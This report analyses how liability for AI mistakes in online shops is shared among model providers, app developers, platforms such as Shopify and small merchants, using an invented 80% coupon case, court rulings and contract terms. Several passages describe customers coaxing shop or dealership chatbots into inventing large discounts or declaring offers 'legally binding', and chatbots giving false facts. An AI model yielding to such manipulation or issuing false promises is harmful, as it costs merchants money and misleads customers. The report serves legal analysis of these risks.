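# Dividing responsibility for AI errors in online commerce among model providers, app developers, platforms and small merchants

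## Who stands between an AI model and a shop's customer?

Online shops hand a growing share of their work to artificial intelligence (AI). Software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answers customers' questions, recommends products, sets prices, grants discounts and helps decide who may buy on credit. A small shop rarely builds any of this itself. It installs an app from an online marketplace, and the app sends questions to a model trained by another company. A third company hosts the shop's website. If the AI misleads a customer or gives stock away, the business held responsible may not be the one that bears the cost.

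Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call this arrangement an algorithmic supply chain. A software firm used to buy components, build them into a product and control the finished product. In an algorithmic supply chain, each firm keeps running its own part, and the others depend on it every time a customer types a question. Much of lawyers' long experience with faulty components and careless subcontractors still applies, but it applies less well when a component's maker can alter it after delivery without the buyer noticing.

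### Four businesses and what each controls

The model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is furthest from the shop's customer. It trains a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it. It chooses the training data, tests the model, decides when to update or retire it, sets the rules on permitted uses and usually runs the model too. Its own customers send text through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's, and pay for each request. Cobbe and colleagues stress how much more control the provider keeps than when software was sold on disks, since it can change or withdraw the service at will. They also report that providers do few checks on who their customers are or what they intend, and that they use standard-form contracts, at least for smaller customers.

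The app developer turns the model into a product for shops. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that reach the model before anything a customer types, and decides which tools the model can use, for example to look up an order or create a discount code. It also writes the code around the model, including any hard limit on what a tool will do. Shopify, a Canadian company, hosts online shops and runs an app marketplace for them. Under its API terms, each app runs on the developer's server or another server outside Shopify, and developers must tell merchants that the developer alone is responsible for the app (Shopify, 2026).

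Shopify is an example of a platform, a company that hosts the shop, the app marketplace or both. Much of its power lies in permissions, which it calls access scopes. According to Shopify's *Manage access scopes*, the developer declares the scopes an app needs, the merchant approves them, and some also need Shopify's approval. One scope lets an app read a shop's discounts and another lets it write them. In a post on Shopify's developer forum, *Write_discounts access scope disappeared from many of our merchants*, an app developer reported that several hundred shops had lost the writing permission within about a week, and that merchants were complaining because the discount function had stopped working. The writing scope doesn't limit the size of a discount, so an app that can create a 10% coupon can also create an 80% one.

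Shopify also reviews apps before it lists them. Under its *App Store requirements*, developers must supply a demonstration video and working test logins, and reviewers may reject an app at their discretion. The requirements also forbid sales tricks such as fake purchase notifications, countdown timers at the checkout and paid extras that an app adds to the basket unasked. A reviewer can spot most of these by using the app for an afternoon, but will probably miss a bad answer that a language model gives once in a thousand conversations. The developer or the model provider may also change the system after the review. Shopify can monitor and audit apps later, and can suspend an app's access without notice if it reasonably believes that the developer is breaking the terms. In an explanation of its enforcement methods, Shopify says that unpublishing an app hides it and stops new installations,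 whereas it notifies merchants when it terminates an app. A shop that already has a faulty app may therefore keep using it while it is unpublished.

The merchant, which sells the goods, is closest to the customer and is usually a small business without AI expertise. It picks the app, fills in the settings, writes the refund and discount policies the app relies on, and keeps prices and stock correct. It has less control over the app's permissions than the consent screen suggests. It can refuse or revoke the permissions the developer has marked optional, but it must grant those the developer has marked required to install the app.

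Some companies fill more than one of these roles. Amazon, for example, hosts sellers and also sells access to AI models. The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines its own roles, which do not exactly match these four.

### The 80% coupon

An invented case shows how the pieces fit together. A customer of a small online shop has £8,000 of goods in the basket and asks the shop's support app whether there is a discount. The app issues a coupon for 80% off, and the customer pays £1,600. The goods cost the shop £5,000, so if it honours the deal it is £3,400 out of pocket. (Against a sale at full price the shop is £6,400 worse off, but £3,000 of that is profit it might never have made, since the customer might not have bought at £8,000.)

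In rough outline, the app's server combines the developer's instructions, the shop's policies and the customer's message and sends them to the model provider. The model returns a request to use the coupon tool with the value 80. The developer's code passes the request to the platform together with an access token, a digital key that carries the permissions the merchant granted. The platform's software finds the permission to create discounts, creates the coupon and applies it at the checkout, and no error message appears at any step.

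The figure could have several causes. The model provider may have released a new version that handles an old instruction differently. The developer may have written a vague instruction or set no maximum discount in the coupon tool. The merchant may have typed 80 instead of 8. The platform may have had no check for discounts that almost no shop would want to give. More than one of these could be true, and none of the four businesses could easily find out alone.

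### What each party cannot see

Cobbe and colleagues call the point in the chain beyond which a firm cannot see the "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but it rarely sees much further.

In the coupon case, the model provider has a contract with the developer but none with the shop. The request passed through the provider's servers, but the provider has no reason to know that 80% off is ruinous here and not part of a clearance sale. The developer knows its own instructions and code but much less about how the provider trained and tested the model, or what the latest update changed. The merchant sees the coupon and perhaps a chat log, but normally cannot read the system prompt and may not know whose model the app uses. The platform has a record of an authorised request for a discount, but not of the conversation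 that led to it, which took place on someone else's servers.

The instructions to the model also come from several parties. The model provider's come first, then the developer's, then the user's message, and each party sees only its own part. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters where in this sequence information appears. The study gave six commercial models 50 demographic descriptors, either in the system prompt, where a developer would put them, or in the user's message. The models' descriptions of people showed more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap grew with model size. In a second test, the models had to allocate resources in 40 scenarios, and placing the information in the system prompt could also push their rankings further from the baseline. The models are several generations old and none was running a shop,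 so the size of the effect is a poor guide to present apps. But a developer could still, in good faith, put a customer's details in a system prompt that the merchant cannot inspect, and so change who gets credit.

A business at the end of the chain may not learn of a risk by asking its suppliers, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains. A supplier may keep a known risk confidential for commercial reasons, or may not realise that it has created one. The risk may also come from the combination of parts and appear only in use, which makes blame particularly hard to assign. A model that is usually sensible about discounts and a coupon tool that follows its instructions exactly may each pass inspection and still produce the £3,400 loss together. Reed and colleagues argue that placing the whole regulatory burden on one party would make it liable for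 matters outside its knowledge and control, though they would still hold the business that uses the AI mainly responsible.

Outsiders cannot see much more of the supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) gathered over 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and used them to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. The map is densest around the 36 model providers from which the researchers began their searches, and it omits private deals. It probably lacks links such as a small shop's subscription to a support app.

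A business can sometimes see further along the AI supply chain, however. Shopify's terms allow it to audit a developer's systems and records, and require the developer to list its service providers if Shopify or the merchant asks. A merchant could presumably learn whose model its app uses, if it knew to ask, but not how often the model errs. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that model providers could check their customers' identities and purposes, as banks do, but expect such measures to reveal only another step or two of the chain.

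How much a model provider can foresee also matters because defendants are usually liable only for harm they could have foreseen. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) observes that the maker of a general-purpose model will find many of its eventual uses hard or impossible to foresee. The paper does not conclude that model providers should escape liability. They keep control of the systems they release, and firms downstream depend on a handful of providers. The difficulty for the law is that the merchant, who knows the most about the shop, has the least power to change the model.

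### Other decisions that go wrong

The coupon benefits the customer at the shop's expense, but more often the customer loses. A support app may wrongly say that a coat is waterproof or that a buyer has 90 days to return it, and chatbots' false promises have already led to disputes. A sales assistant may manipulate customers with invented scarcity or false urgency. A credit tool may refuse people payment by instalments because of their sex or ethnic origin, or because of a proxy such as their postcode. Pricing apps that many competing shops use may move their prices up together, so that every customer pays a little more and can't easily notice. An app may also wrongly say that two cleaning products are safe to mix.

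Dangerous product advice can seriously injure someone, while the other mistakes mostly cost money. Lawyers call a financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage "pure economic loss". Courts are much more reluctant to award damages for it when the parties have no contract. The kind of harm may therefore affect the outcome more than the kind of AI involved.

### Duty, compensation and the final burden

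Asking who is "responsible" for such a mistake combines three separate questions. The first is who owed a regulatory duty, which a public authority enforces whether or not anybody has lost money. The second is who must compensate the injured person. The third is who bears the final loss after the business that paid has used any right of recourse, meaning a right to recover some or all of the money from another liable party.

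The answers can differ. The EU AI Act contains extensive regulatory duties but, according to *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (SCL, 2026), does not deal with liability between private parties. A company may therefore break the Act without the Act giving the injured customer a claim for damages. The business that compensates the customer may also be different from the one that finally bears the loss. In product liability, as Wang and colleagues describe it, every party in the chain of sale is liable to the injured person, and the court lets them sort out who ultimately pays. Liability is called joint and several when the injured person can claim the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. In the coupon case, the shop may have broken no regulatory duty but may still have to hand over the goods for £1,600, and it may or may not get its £3,400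 back from the app developer.

The legal routes to compensation are mostly old. An AI system is not a legal person and owns nothing, so any claim has to be made against a person or a business. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, set out the routes for England and Wales in a July 2026 legal statement that does not bind the courts. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce expects contract to be the main way of allocating liability for AI, with negligence as the main framework where no contract allocates it.

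Negligence is liability for carelessness. The claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm, the usual requirements listed in Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream.

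Strict liability applies without proof of carelessness. The best-known example is the law on defective products, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for an injury even if it took every reasonable precaution.

A party that breaks a contract generally owes the other side compensation for its loss, often even if it was careful. Usually, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The customer with the coupon bought from the shop and ordinarily has no contract for the goods with anyone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* points out that contracts are also likely to link the businesses further up the chain, including model and tool developers.

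## Who answers to the customer when a shop's AI makes a bad promise?

A customer with a complaint about an AI's promise will usually go to the shop first, because the shop's name is on the website and the receipt, the contract is with the shop, and the customer has probably never heard of the app developer or the model provider. Courts have mostly treated an AI's statements as those of the business using it to serve customers. They have much less often had to decide whether that business must also honour a deal the AI made, which the shop in the coupon case needs to know.

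### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first purchase. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the difference.

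Air Canada argued to the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Later commentary, such as Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, attributes the separate-entity theory to Air Canada, but the words are Rivers's paraphrase of a defence the airline barely made.

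Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a service. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it could not say why a customer should trust one part of its website over another. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare.

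Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares with taxes and charges. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, not the C$1,630.36 he used, so Moffatt seems to have received C$10 too little.) Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that it did not come from a court. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked or provide a copy of the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A better-prepared defendant could mount a stronger defence on the same facts. Negligent misrepresentation also requires carelessness, so a shop that chose a reputable app and tested it on likely questions could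 argue that it had been careful despite a rare wrong answer. Air Canada never made that argument.

### Later rulings in Germany and China

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result after hearing much fuller argument. The case concerned Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose two managing directors appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 its chatbot said in three answers that they were medical specialists. They had never completed specialist training, and two of the three titles it gave them don't exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued the company, has published the judgment.

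A small merchant would probably try the same defences as Aesthetify. The company said that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside contractor had built and trained it, and that the company website texts used to train it contained no false claim about the directors. The court held that the chatbot was merely a technical means that the company used to communicate with customers and could sufficiently control. As evidence of that control, the court noted that the false answers stopped when, after the complaint, the company had the chatbot altered with a new instruction and a filter on the German word for a medical specialist. The company was also responsible for its contractor's work. The court said Aesthetify would have lost even if liability had required carelessness, because it should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and made sure the answers were correct before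 launch.

The evidence of control would be weaker against a merchant who rents a standard app and can't change its instructions or filters. But that merchant can still switch the app off, and the court's broader reason, that a business is responsible for the statements of a system it puts on its own website, would apply just as well.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the Canadian and German rulings as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a website. The German case offers little guidance on whether a business must honor a chatbot's promise, though, because it arose under unfair-competition law. The court ordered the company to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter, but customers received nothing. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, because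 the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case note by the law firm CMS. The Hamm judges also left open whether a business must answer for statements that a user provokes with leading questions.

A Chinese court has refused to hold a company to its AI's promise, but the company was the model provider, not a shop. In 2025 a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus, insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, for 9,999 yuan, and lost. The judgment is not public, but two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons summarise the court's reasons in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*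 (2026). The court held that an AI can't make a binding promise of its own, and it found no evidence that the company had used the chatbot to convey any intention to pay. It also held that the user could not reasonably rely on such a promise, since the output of generative AI is inherently uncertain. It found that the company was not negligent, because it had displayed prominent warnings and taken the usual technical precautions.

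A shop would find it harder to rely on the argument about intention. Unlike a general chatbot, a shop's assistant speaks about the shop's own goods and terms, and a merchant who gives it a coupon tool is using it to convey prices. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the Chinese cases to mean that control and commercial benefit raise the duty a court will expect.

The point about reliance would greatly help shops if other courts adopted it, because every generative chatbot gives uncertain answers. The Hamm court rejected a version of it, Aesthetify's argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told. The judges thought that many consumers place special trust in a computer's answer because they see machines as less fallible than people. They added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted them. Neither court seems to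 have had survey evidence of what customers believe, which would be useful.

Model providers can't rely on the Hangzhou result when they publish the AI's words themselves. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held that a search engine's AI-generated overviews are the operator's own content, so the operator was directly liable for false statements in them about businesses (LG München I, 2026).

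### English law without a test case

England has no comparable judgment. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a person. The taskforce thinks that a business may be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf, or if it states or implies that the chatbot's statements are correct. A shop whose assistant greets customers under the shop's logo seems to meet the first condition.

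Young (2026) argues in *When chatbots mislead* that the problem goes deeper, because the traditional rules on misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency. For example, a business that induces a contract by a false statement can escape damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 if it proves that it believed the statement on reasonable grounds. When a chatbot invents a returns policy, nobody at the shop has any belief about it. Read literally, the Act would deny the shop this defence, though a court might instead ask whether the shop had good reason to trust the app.

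Lawyers also disagree about warnings. Shoosmiths advises businesses to tell users that a chatbot is AI and may be wrong. Hinojosa argues that courts should let customers rely on answers given in the business's name through an official service channel, despite a standard disclaimer. Hinojosa's view seems better for prices and refunds, because customers have little reason to ask an assistant about them if they can't believe the answers. A warning beside a particular answer, such as advice to check a medical claim, deserves more weight than a line at the foot of the chat window.

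English courts may take a long time to rule on this question. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, suggests that a claim over a chatbot's careless statement may be impractical to take to court. Moffatt could pursue C$880 without a lawyer because the tribunal charged only C$125 in fees and held no hearing.

### Two disputed bargains

A wrong discount differs from a wrong fact because a customer claiming misrepresentation must show a loss from relying on the statement. If the shop cancels and refunds an order placed with a coupon, the customer has lost little more than time. To get the goods at the discounted price of £1,600, the customer needs a contract at that price. Two disputes from 2026 raised this issue, but neither reached a judge.

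The invented coupon case resembles a story that the owner of a small UK business posted on a Reddit legal advice forum on 6 February 2026, asking for help. The anonymous post is the only source, with no chat log or account from the customer to check it against. According to dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant*, the chatbot answered questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. and had done so without trouble for over six months. Then a customer spent an hour chatting with it. He had it demonstrate its arithmetic, moved on to percentage discounts on a theoretical order and acted impressed. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off and later raised the offer to 80%.

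The checkout rejected the code because the chatbot had no power to create codes. According to Hinojosa, the customer placed an order worth over £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit and wrote the code in the order comments. The owner cancelled the order, the customer threatened to sue, and the owner refunded the deposit.

In the second dispute, Zach Giacomelli faced a large repair bill on his 2021 BMW X3 and asked BMW Toronto, which had sold it to him, about selling it back. A chatbot called Quinn replied by text, asked about the car and offered C$27,162.79. The Drive reports that this was exactly what he still owed on the car, and that he didn't know Quinn was a chatbot. He accepted, and Quinn booked an appointment to complete the sale. An employee then called to withdraw the offer, explaining that the chatbot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price. *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026),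 published in Canadian Auto Dealer, reports that the dealership reinstated the offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it. Publicity settled the dispute, so the outcome doesn't show what Canadian contract law requires.

### Did anyone at the shop agree?

In the United States, a merchant cannot defend itself by arguing that no human at the shop agreed to 80% off. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, provides that an "electronic agent" can form a contract with an individual. An electronic agent is a program that acts or responds without a person's review. The individual need only freely do something that they know, or have reason to know, will make the program complete the transaction, such as pressing the payment button.

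Suppose the shop in the coupon case is American and the customer is innocent. Section 14 allows the purchase to form a contract. It would also allow this if the customer had got the coupon by flattering the program for an hour, because the section applies regardless of how the customer talked to it. But ordinary law still determines the contract's terms, so Section 14 does not fix the price at £1,600, and the shop keeps its other defences.

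English law has no equivalent of section 14 but reaches much the same result. In 1971 the Court of Appeal treated an automatic machine at a car park entrance as making the operator's offer, though no employee was present. The timing of acceptance may matter more. Under many online shops' terms, an order is only the customer's offer, which the shop accepts when it dispatches the goods. A merchant with such a term who notices the coupon before dispatch can probably cancel the order and refund either customer. Without such a term, applying the coupon and taking the money at checkout looks very much like acceptance.

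### Did the chatbot seem to have authority?

Under the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others, an employee has actual authority to do what the employer has permitted. Apparent authority binds the employer even to an unauthorised deal if the employer's own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the employee could make it. Hinojosa would apply this to chatbots, because the business chooses the tool and gives it a customer-service role, while the customer cannot see its limits.

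An innocent coupon customer has a strong case under this approach. The merchant put the assistant on its website and approved its permission to create discounts, and the shop's own checkout accepted the code. Clearance sales also sometimes reach 80% off. The customer who spent an hour pressing the bot has a weaker case, because apparent authority protects only a reasonable belief. Someone who watches a discount climb from 25% to 80% in return for compliments has good reason to doubt that it reflects shop policy. But haggling is lawful and a long chat does not prove bad faith, so the merchant would need the chat log as evidence, and the app developer may hold it.

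One legal objection is that software can't be an agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This objection may leave the merchant worse off, because an offer made through an instrument is the merchant's own. The merchant can't disown it as the act of an unauthorised agent and must instead argue that it made a mistake.

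### Did the customer know it was a mistake?

Courts rarely release a business from a contract just because it made a mistake, but they are more willing to do so when the other side knew, or should have known, of the mistake. In a 1939 English case, a seller quoted hare skins by the pound when it meant by the piece, which cut the price to about a third. The buyer could not enforce the deal because he must have realised the seller's mistake. The American *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* similarly lets a party avoid a contract for a serious mistake about a basic assumption if the other party had reason to know of it, provided the mistaken party does not bear the risk of the mistake.

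The merchant has a strong defence against the customer who worked on the chatbot for an hour. The defence is even stronger against Chris Bakke, a technology executive. Gizmodo reported that he prompted a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to call its absurdly cheap offer "legally binding". He dictated the phrase and posted the screenshots as a joke.

Even an innocent customer might not be able to keep the discount. Under the American test, the result depends on what the customer had reason to know, and a court might think that no customer would expect £6,400 off just for asking. A trade buyer who knows the wholesale price would be more likely to lose than someone buying a sofa for the first time. But the merchant chose to let a fallible program set discounts without a limit, and a court could say that the merchant accepted this risk when it switched the app on.

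A Singapore case about automated trading shows another weakness in the defence. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led its software to complete trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. The Court of Appeal held, by a majority, that the trades were binding because the losing traders had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades. A merchant who says "I never thought the app would do that" has made the same kind of mistake. However, Singapore law does not bind English or American judges, and the winning side's trades were made by a program whose programmer had not set out to exploit an error, an excuse the hour-long customer does not have.

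The UK owner was probably right to cancel. The customer had pressed the chatbot for an hour, and the checkout had told him that the code did not work. His order with a note in the comments looks like an offer that the shop was free to decline, although he could argue that the shop accepted it by taking a deposit. Giacomelli, the customer in the other real dispute, had a better claim. He negotiated with what he took to be an employee, and a dealer could plausibly offer the sum that would clear a customer's loan.

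The mistake defence also works best against errors so large that a merchant would notice them anyway. If a chatbot offers 15% off when the shop meant 10%, the shop will almost always have to honour the offer, and a thousand such orders may cost it more than a single order with a huge mistaken discount.

### The loss left with the merchant

None of these doctrines settles whether the merchant can recover its loss from the app developer or the model provider, because each covers only dealings between the shop and the customer. The Moffatt decision doesn't mention who built the chatbot. The Hamm court held Aesthetify responsible to outsiders for its contractor, without deciding whether the contractor had to reimburse it. Taylor Wessing (2026) note that guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also holds businesses responsible for AI agents that somebody else designed or supplied.

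According to Shoosmiths, a business in England that uses an AI tool to carry out a duty it cannot legally delegate remains liable to the person harmed, but it may be able to claim a contribution from the tool's developer if their contract allows it. Contribution generally requires both businesses to be liable to the injured person for the same damage. It may be available when a chatbot has misled a customer about a refund, but it is harder to apply to the coupon case, where the customer got a bargain and suffered no damage. The shop itself lost the £3,400, and the most obvious basis for recovering it is the shop's contract with the app developer.

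## How do the contracts along the chain divide the loss?

Whether the shop in the coupon case can recover any of its £3,400 from the app developer depends on terms it accepted with a click. The developer has its own contracts with Shopify and the model provider. The clauses that matter most are liability caps, which limit how much one party can owe another, and indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from specified claims, such as a customer's lawsuit. The large suppliers use both, and the merchant and the developer together bear nearly all of the loss.

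### Shopify and the app developer

Shopify dictates part of the agreement between developer and merchant. Under its API terms of 27 February 2026, the developer must tell merchants that it is solely responsible for the app and that Shopify is not liable for any fault in the app or any harm it causes. Shopify also forbids some terms that would hurt merchants. Since January 2025, for example, a developer generally may not stop a merchant from building a competing product. But Shopify does not require the developer to carry insurance, accept any minimum liability or promise that the app works. A developer can therefore declare itself solely responsible for the app and, in the same contract, limit its liability to a few hundred pounds.

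A merchant would have only a weak argument that the declaration is itself a promise to pay. The declaration has to cover any liability arising from the merchant's use of the app, but its wording is there to protect Shopify, and courts usually give a specific cap priority over a general statement of responsibility.

The developer also indemnifies Shopify, including for legal fees, against claims arising from the app's poor performance or from the developer's dealings with any merchant. If the coupon shop sued Shopify, the developer would have to pay for Shopify's defence. Shopify excludes liability to the developer for every kind of damages and caps anything it might still owe at $100. One developer reported on Shopify's forum that its app had lost permission to write discounts in several hundred shops. Under these terms, that developer could claim at most $100, however many customers it lost.

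### Shopify and the merchant

Shopify's *Terms of Service*, last updated on 1 August 2026, make the merchant the seller of record (the business legally treated as the seller) for every sale. The merchant's use of other companies' apps is "entirely at your own risk and discretion". Shopify excludes liability for both direct and indirect damages, even if it was negligent. Unless the law overrides that exclusion, the coupon shop has no contractual claim for damages against Shopify.

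The merchant also has to acknowledge that Shopify has "no control" over these apps. That is hard to reconcile with the API terms, which let Shopify monitor an app, audit its developer and cut off its access without notice. Shopify decides whether an app can create a coupon, though not what the app tells a customer. It may also receive a share of revenue from the apps merchants use.

Merchants must indemnify Shopify against claims arising from their use of an app. If a shopper sued Shopify over a support app's bad advice, Shopify might therefore be able to recover from the developer, the merchant or both. The merchant's indemnity also protects "Shopify partners", and the API terms define a "Partner" as anyone who has joined the partner programme, as most app developers must. On a literal reading, the merchant has promised to protect the developer against claims about the developer's own app.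 A court might read the phrase more narrowly. The terms also generally prevent outsiders from enforcing them, so the developer probably could not sue on the promise.

Merchants get no better terms when Shopify supplies the AI. They are responsible for everything in their shop, including material they create with Shopify's tools. In its advice on generating text, Shopify warns that language models sometimes produce irrelevant, nonsensical or offensive output, and says merchants must review it before publishing. This is fair for a product description, which the merchant can read before it goes live, but it makes no sense for a support assistant that answers customers without the merchant seeing the reply first.

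Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service*, dated 6 October 2026, cover sales made inside other companies' AI assistants and apps. The outside company can restyle the checkout and override some of the merchant's design choices, and the merchant's custom delivery options may not appear. A merchant that needs the missing settings has to consider switching the channel off. The merchant is still the seller of record and is responsible for the whole transaction with the customer, and Shopify accepts no liability for the outside company.

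Commerce, the company behind the rival platform BigCommerce, has similar terms. Its undated *AI Features Addendum* makes the merchant responsible for the accuracy of AI output and disclaims Commerce's liability for errors in it and for any decision based on it. Commerce also excludes AI output from any indemnity it offers against intellectual property claims, such as a claim that a generated image copies someone's work. The main model providers do indemnify their business customers against such claims, so a platform may receive protection from its supplier that it does not pass on to the merchant.

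### What model providers promise

The app developer buys access to the model on the model provider's standard business terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. This report compares them with the services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025, which a version dated 1 January 2026 has replaced. ConductAtlas reports that the new version still limits liability to twelve months' fees, excludes lost profits and requires disputes to go to private arbitration instead of court.

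| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service will match its documentation in all material respects; no promise of accurate output | No promise of accurate, complete or error-free output |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities |
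| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Indemnity from the customer | Claims related to its applications or content, or to use that breaches the agreement | Claims related to inputs or to prohibited uses |

OpenAI's promise to match its documentation is narrow, but it could give a developer a claim. Suppose the documentation guaranteed that the model would never exceed a maximum written into a tool's definition. A developer who set a maximum discount of 15% would have a claim if the model returned 80%. If the developer had set no maximum, a request for 80% off would be consistent with the documentation.

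It is even harder to bring a claim over a model update that makes an app more generous with discounts. OpenAI must notify customers if an update materially reduces the service's functionality, and a customer then has five business days to give notice that it is leaving. But an update that leads to larger discounts arguably does not reduce functionality.

Anthropic also requires its customers to warn users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. This may help Anthropic in a dispute with the developer, but it would help a shop much less before a court that reasons like the one in Hamm. The contract can require the developer to warn users not to rely, without checking, on the answers that the merchant installed the app to give.

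The model providers' indemnities cover a narrow range of claims. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, extend its indemnity to claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. They exclude output that the customer has modified or combined with products from elsewhere, which could include much of what an app developer does. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude trademark claims based on using the output in trade, as shops do, so the indemnity probably won't help if the app writes a product description that misuses a rival's brand name. Google has offered a similar intellectual property indemnity since 2023. Neither OpenAI's indemnity nor Anthropic's covers a false refund promise, an unfair credit refusal or an 80% coupon. Both protect the model provider's direct customer, here the developer, and not the shops that use its app.

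The developer's promise to the model provider is much wider. Under the May 2025 text, a developer must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the developer's application, and the liability cap does not limit that indemnity. Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, though claims "related to" inputs might cover a lot, since every answer responds to an input. Both companies also restrict how customers may use their models. OpenAI's customers must not let their users break the law or violate other people's rights with the service. A merchant that sets up its sales assistant to make false claims of scarcity may therefore put the developer in breach of a contract the merchant has never seen.

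In the agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI removed the customer's duty to indemnify it, probably because federal law generally bars agencies from making open-ended promises to pay. But it kept the twelve-month cap and the refusal to promise accurate output. A two-person app developer is unlikely to negotiate better terms than the US government.

### The £3,400 on its way up the chain

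Suppose the coupon app costs £50 a month and the developer, like the two model providers, caps its liability at twelve months' fees, which comes to £600. Suppose also that the developer pays its model provider £40,000 a year for all the shops it serves, and that the coupon went wrong because the developer set no maximum discount.

The shop must first show that the developer broke the contract. If the developer supplies the app "as is", with no promise about how well it works, the shop may struggle to do so. English law implies a term that a business supplying a service will use reasonable care and skill, and a coupon tool with no maximum arguably falls short of that. But a developer's terms may try to exclude this implied promise too. Suppose they don't, and the shop wins. It receives £600 and bears the other £2,800 itself. (It will probably get nothing for the £3,000 of profit it might have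 made at full price, since contracts like these usually exclude lost profits.)

The developer has now lost £600 and may try to recover it from the model provider. The claim is well below the provider's £40,000 cap, but the provider never promised that the model would choose sensible discounts, and in this example the developer's own tool caused the problem. Even with a good claim, a British developer using Anthropic's model would have to take it to an arbitrator in Dublin, which would make little sense for £600. Shopify's exclusion blocks the shop's claim against the platform. In the end, the merchant bears £2,800 of the loss, the developer bears £600, and the model provider and the platform bear nothing.

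The shop can fare worse and bear the whole £3,400. If a model update caused the error and the developer had tested its app properly, the developer may not have broken any promise to the shop, and the shop has no contract with the model provider. The shop also bears the whole loss if the merchant typed 80 instead of 8, though few people would object to that.

The caps matter more when one fault affects many shops at once. Suppose an update makes the app issue the same costly coupon in 1,000 shops, and the developer is at fault for not testing it before release. The shops lose £3.4 million between them. The developer owes them up to £600,000, the total they paid it in a year. Even if the developer could prove a breach by the model provider, it could recover at most £40,000 from the provider. A small developer would probably go bankrupt before it had paid most of the shops, so a capped claim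 for £600 might be worth only a few pounds.

### Are the terms reasonable?

Suppliers have a reasonable case for these terms. A developer that earns £600 a year from a shop cannot sensibly guarantee every sale the shop makes. A model provider sells the same model to hospitals, schools and furniture shops, and can't foresee all their uses. The merchant knows its margins and chooses its settings. Shopify tells merchants on its help page *AI-powered tools* that they control what each tool can access and do in their store.

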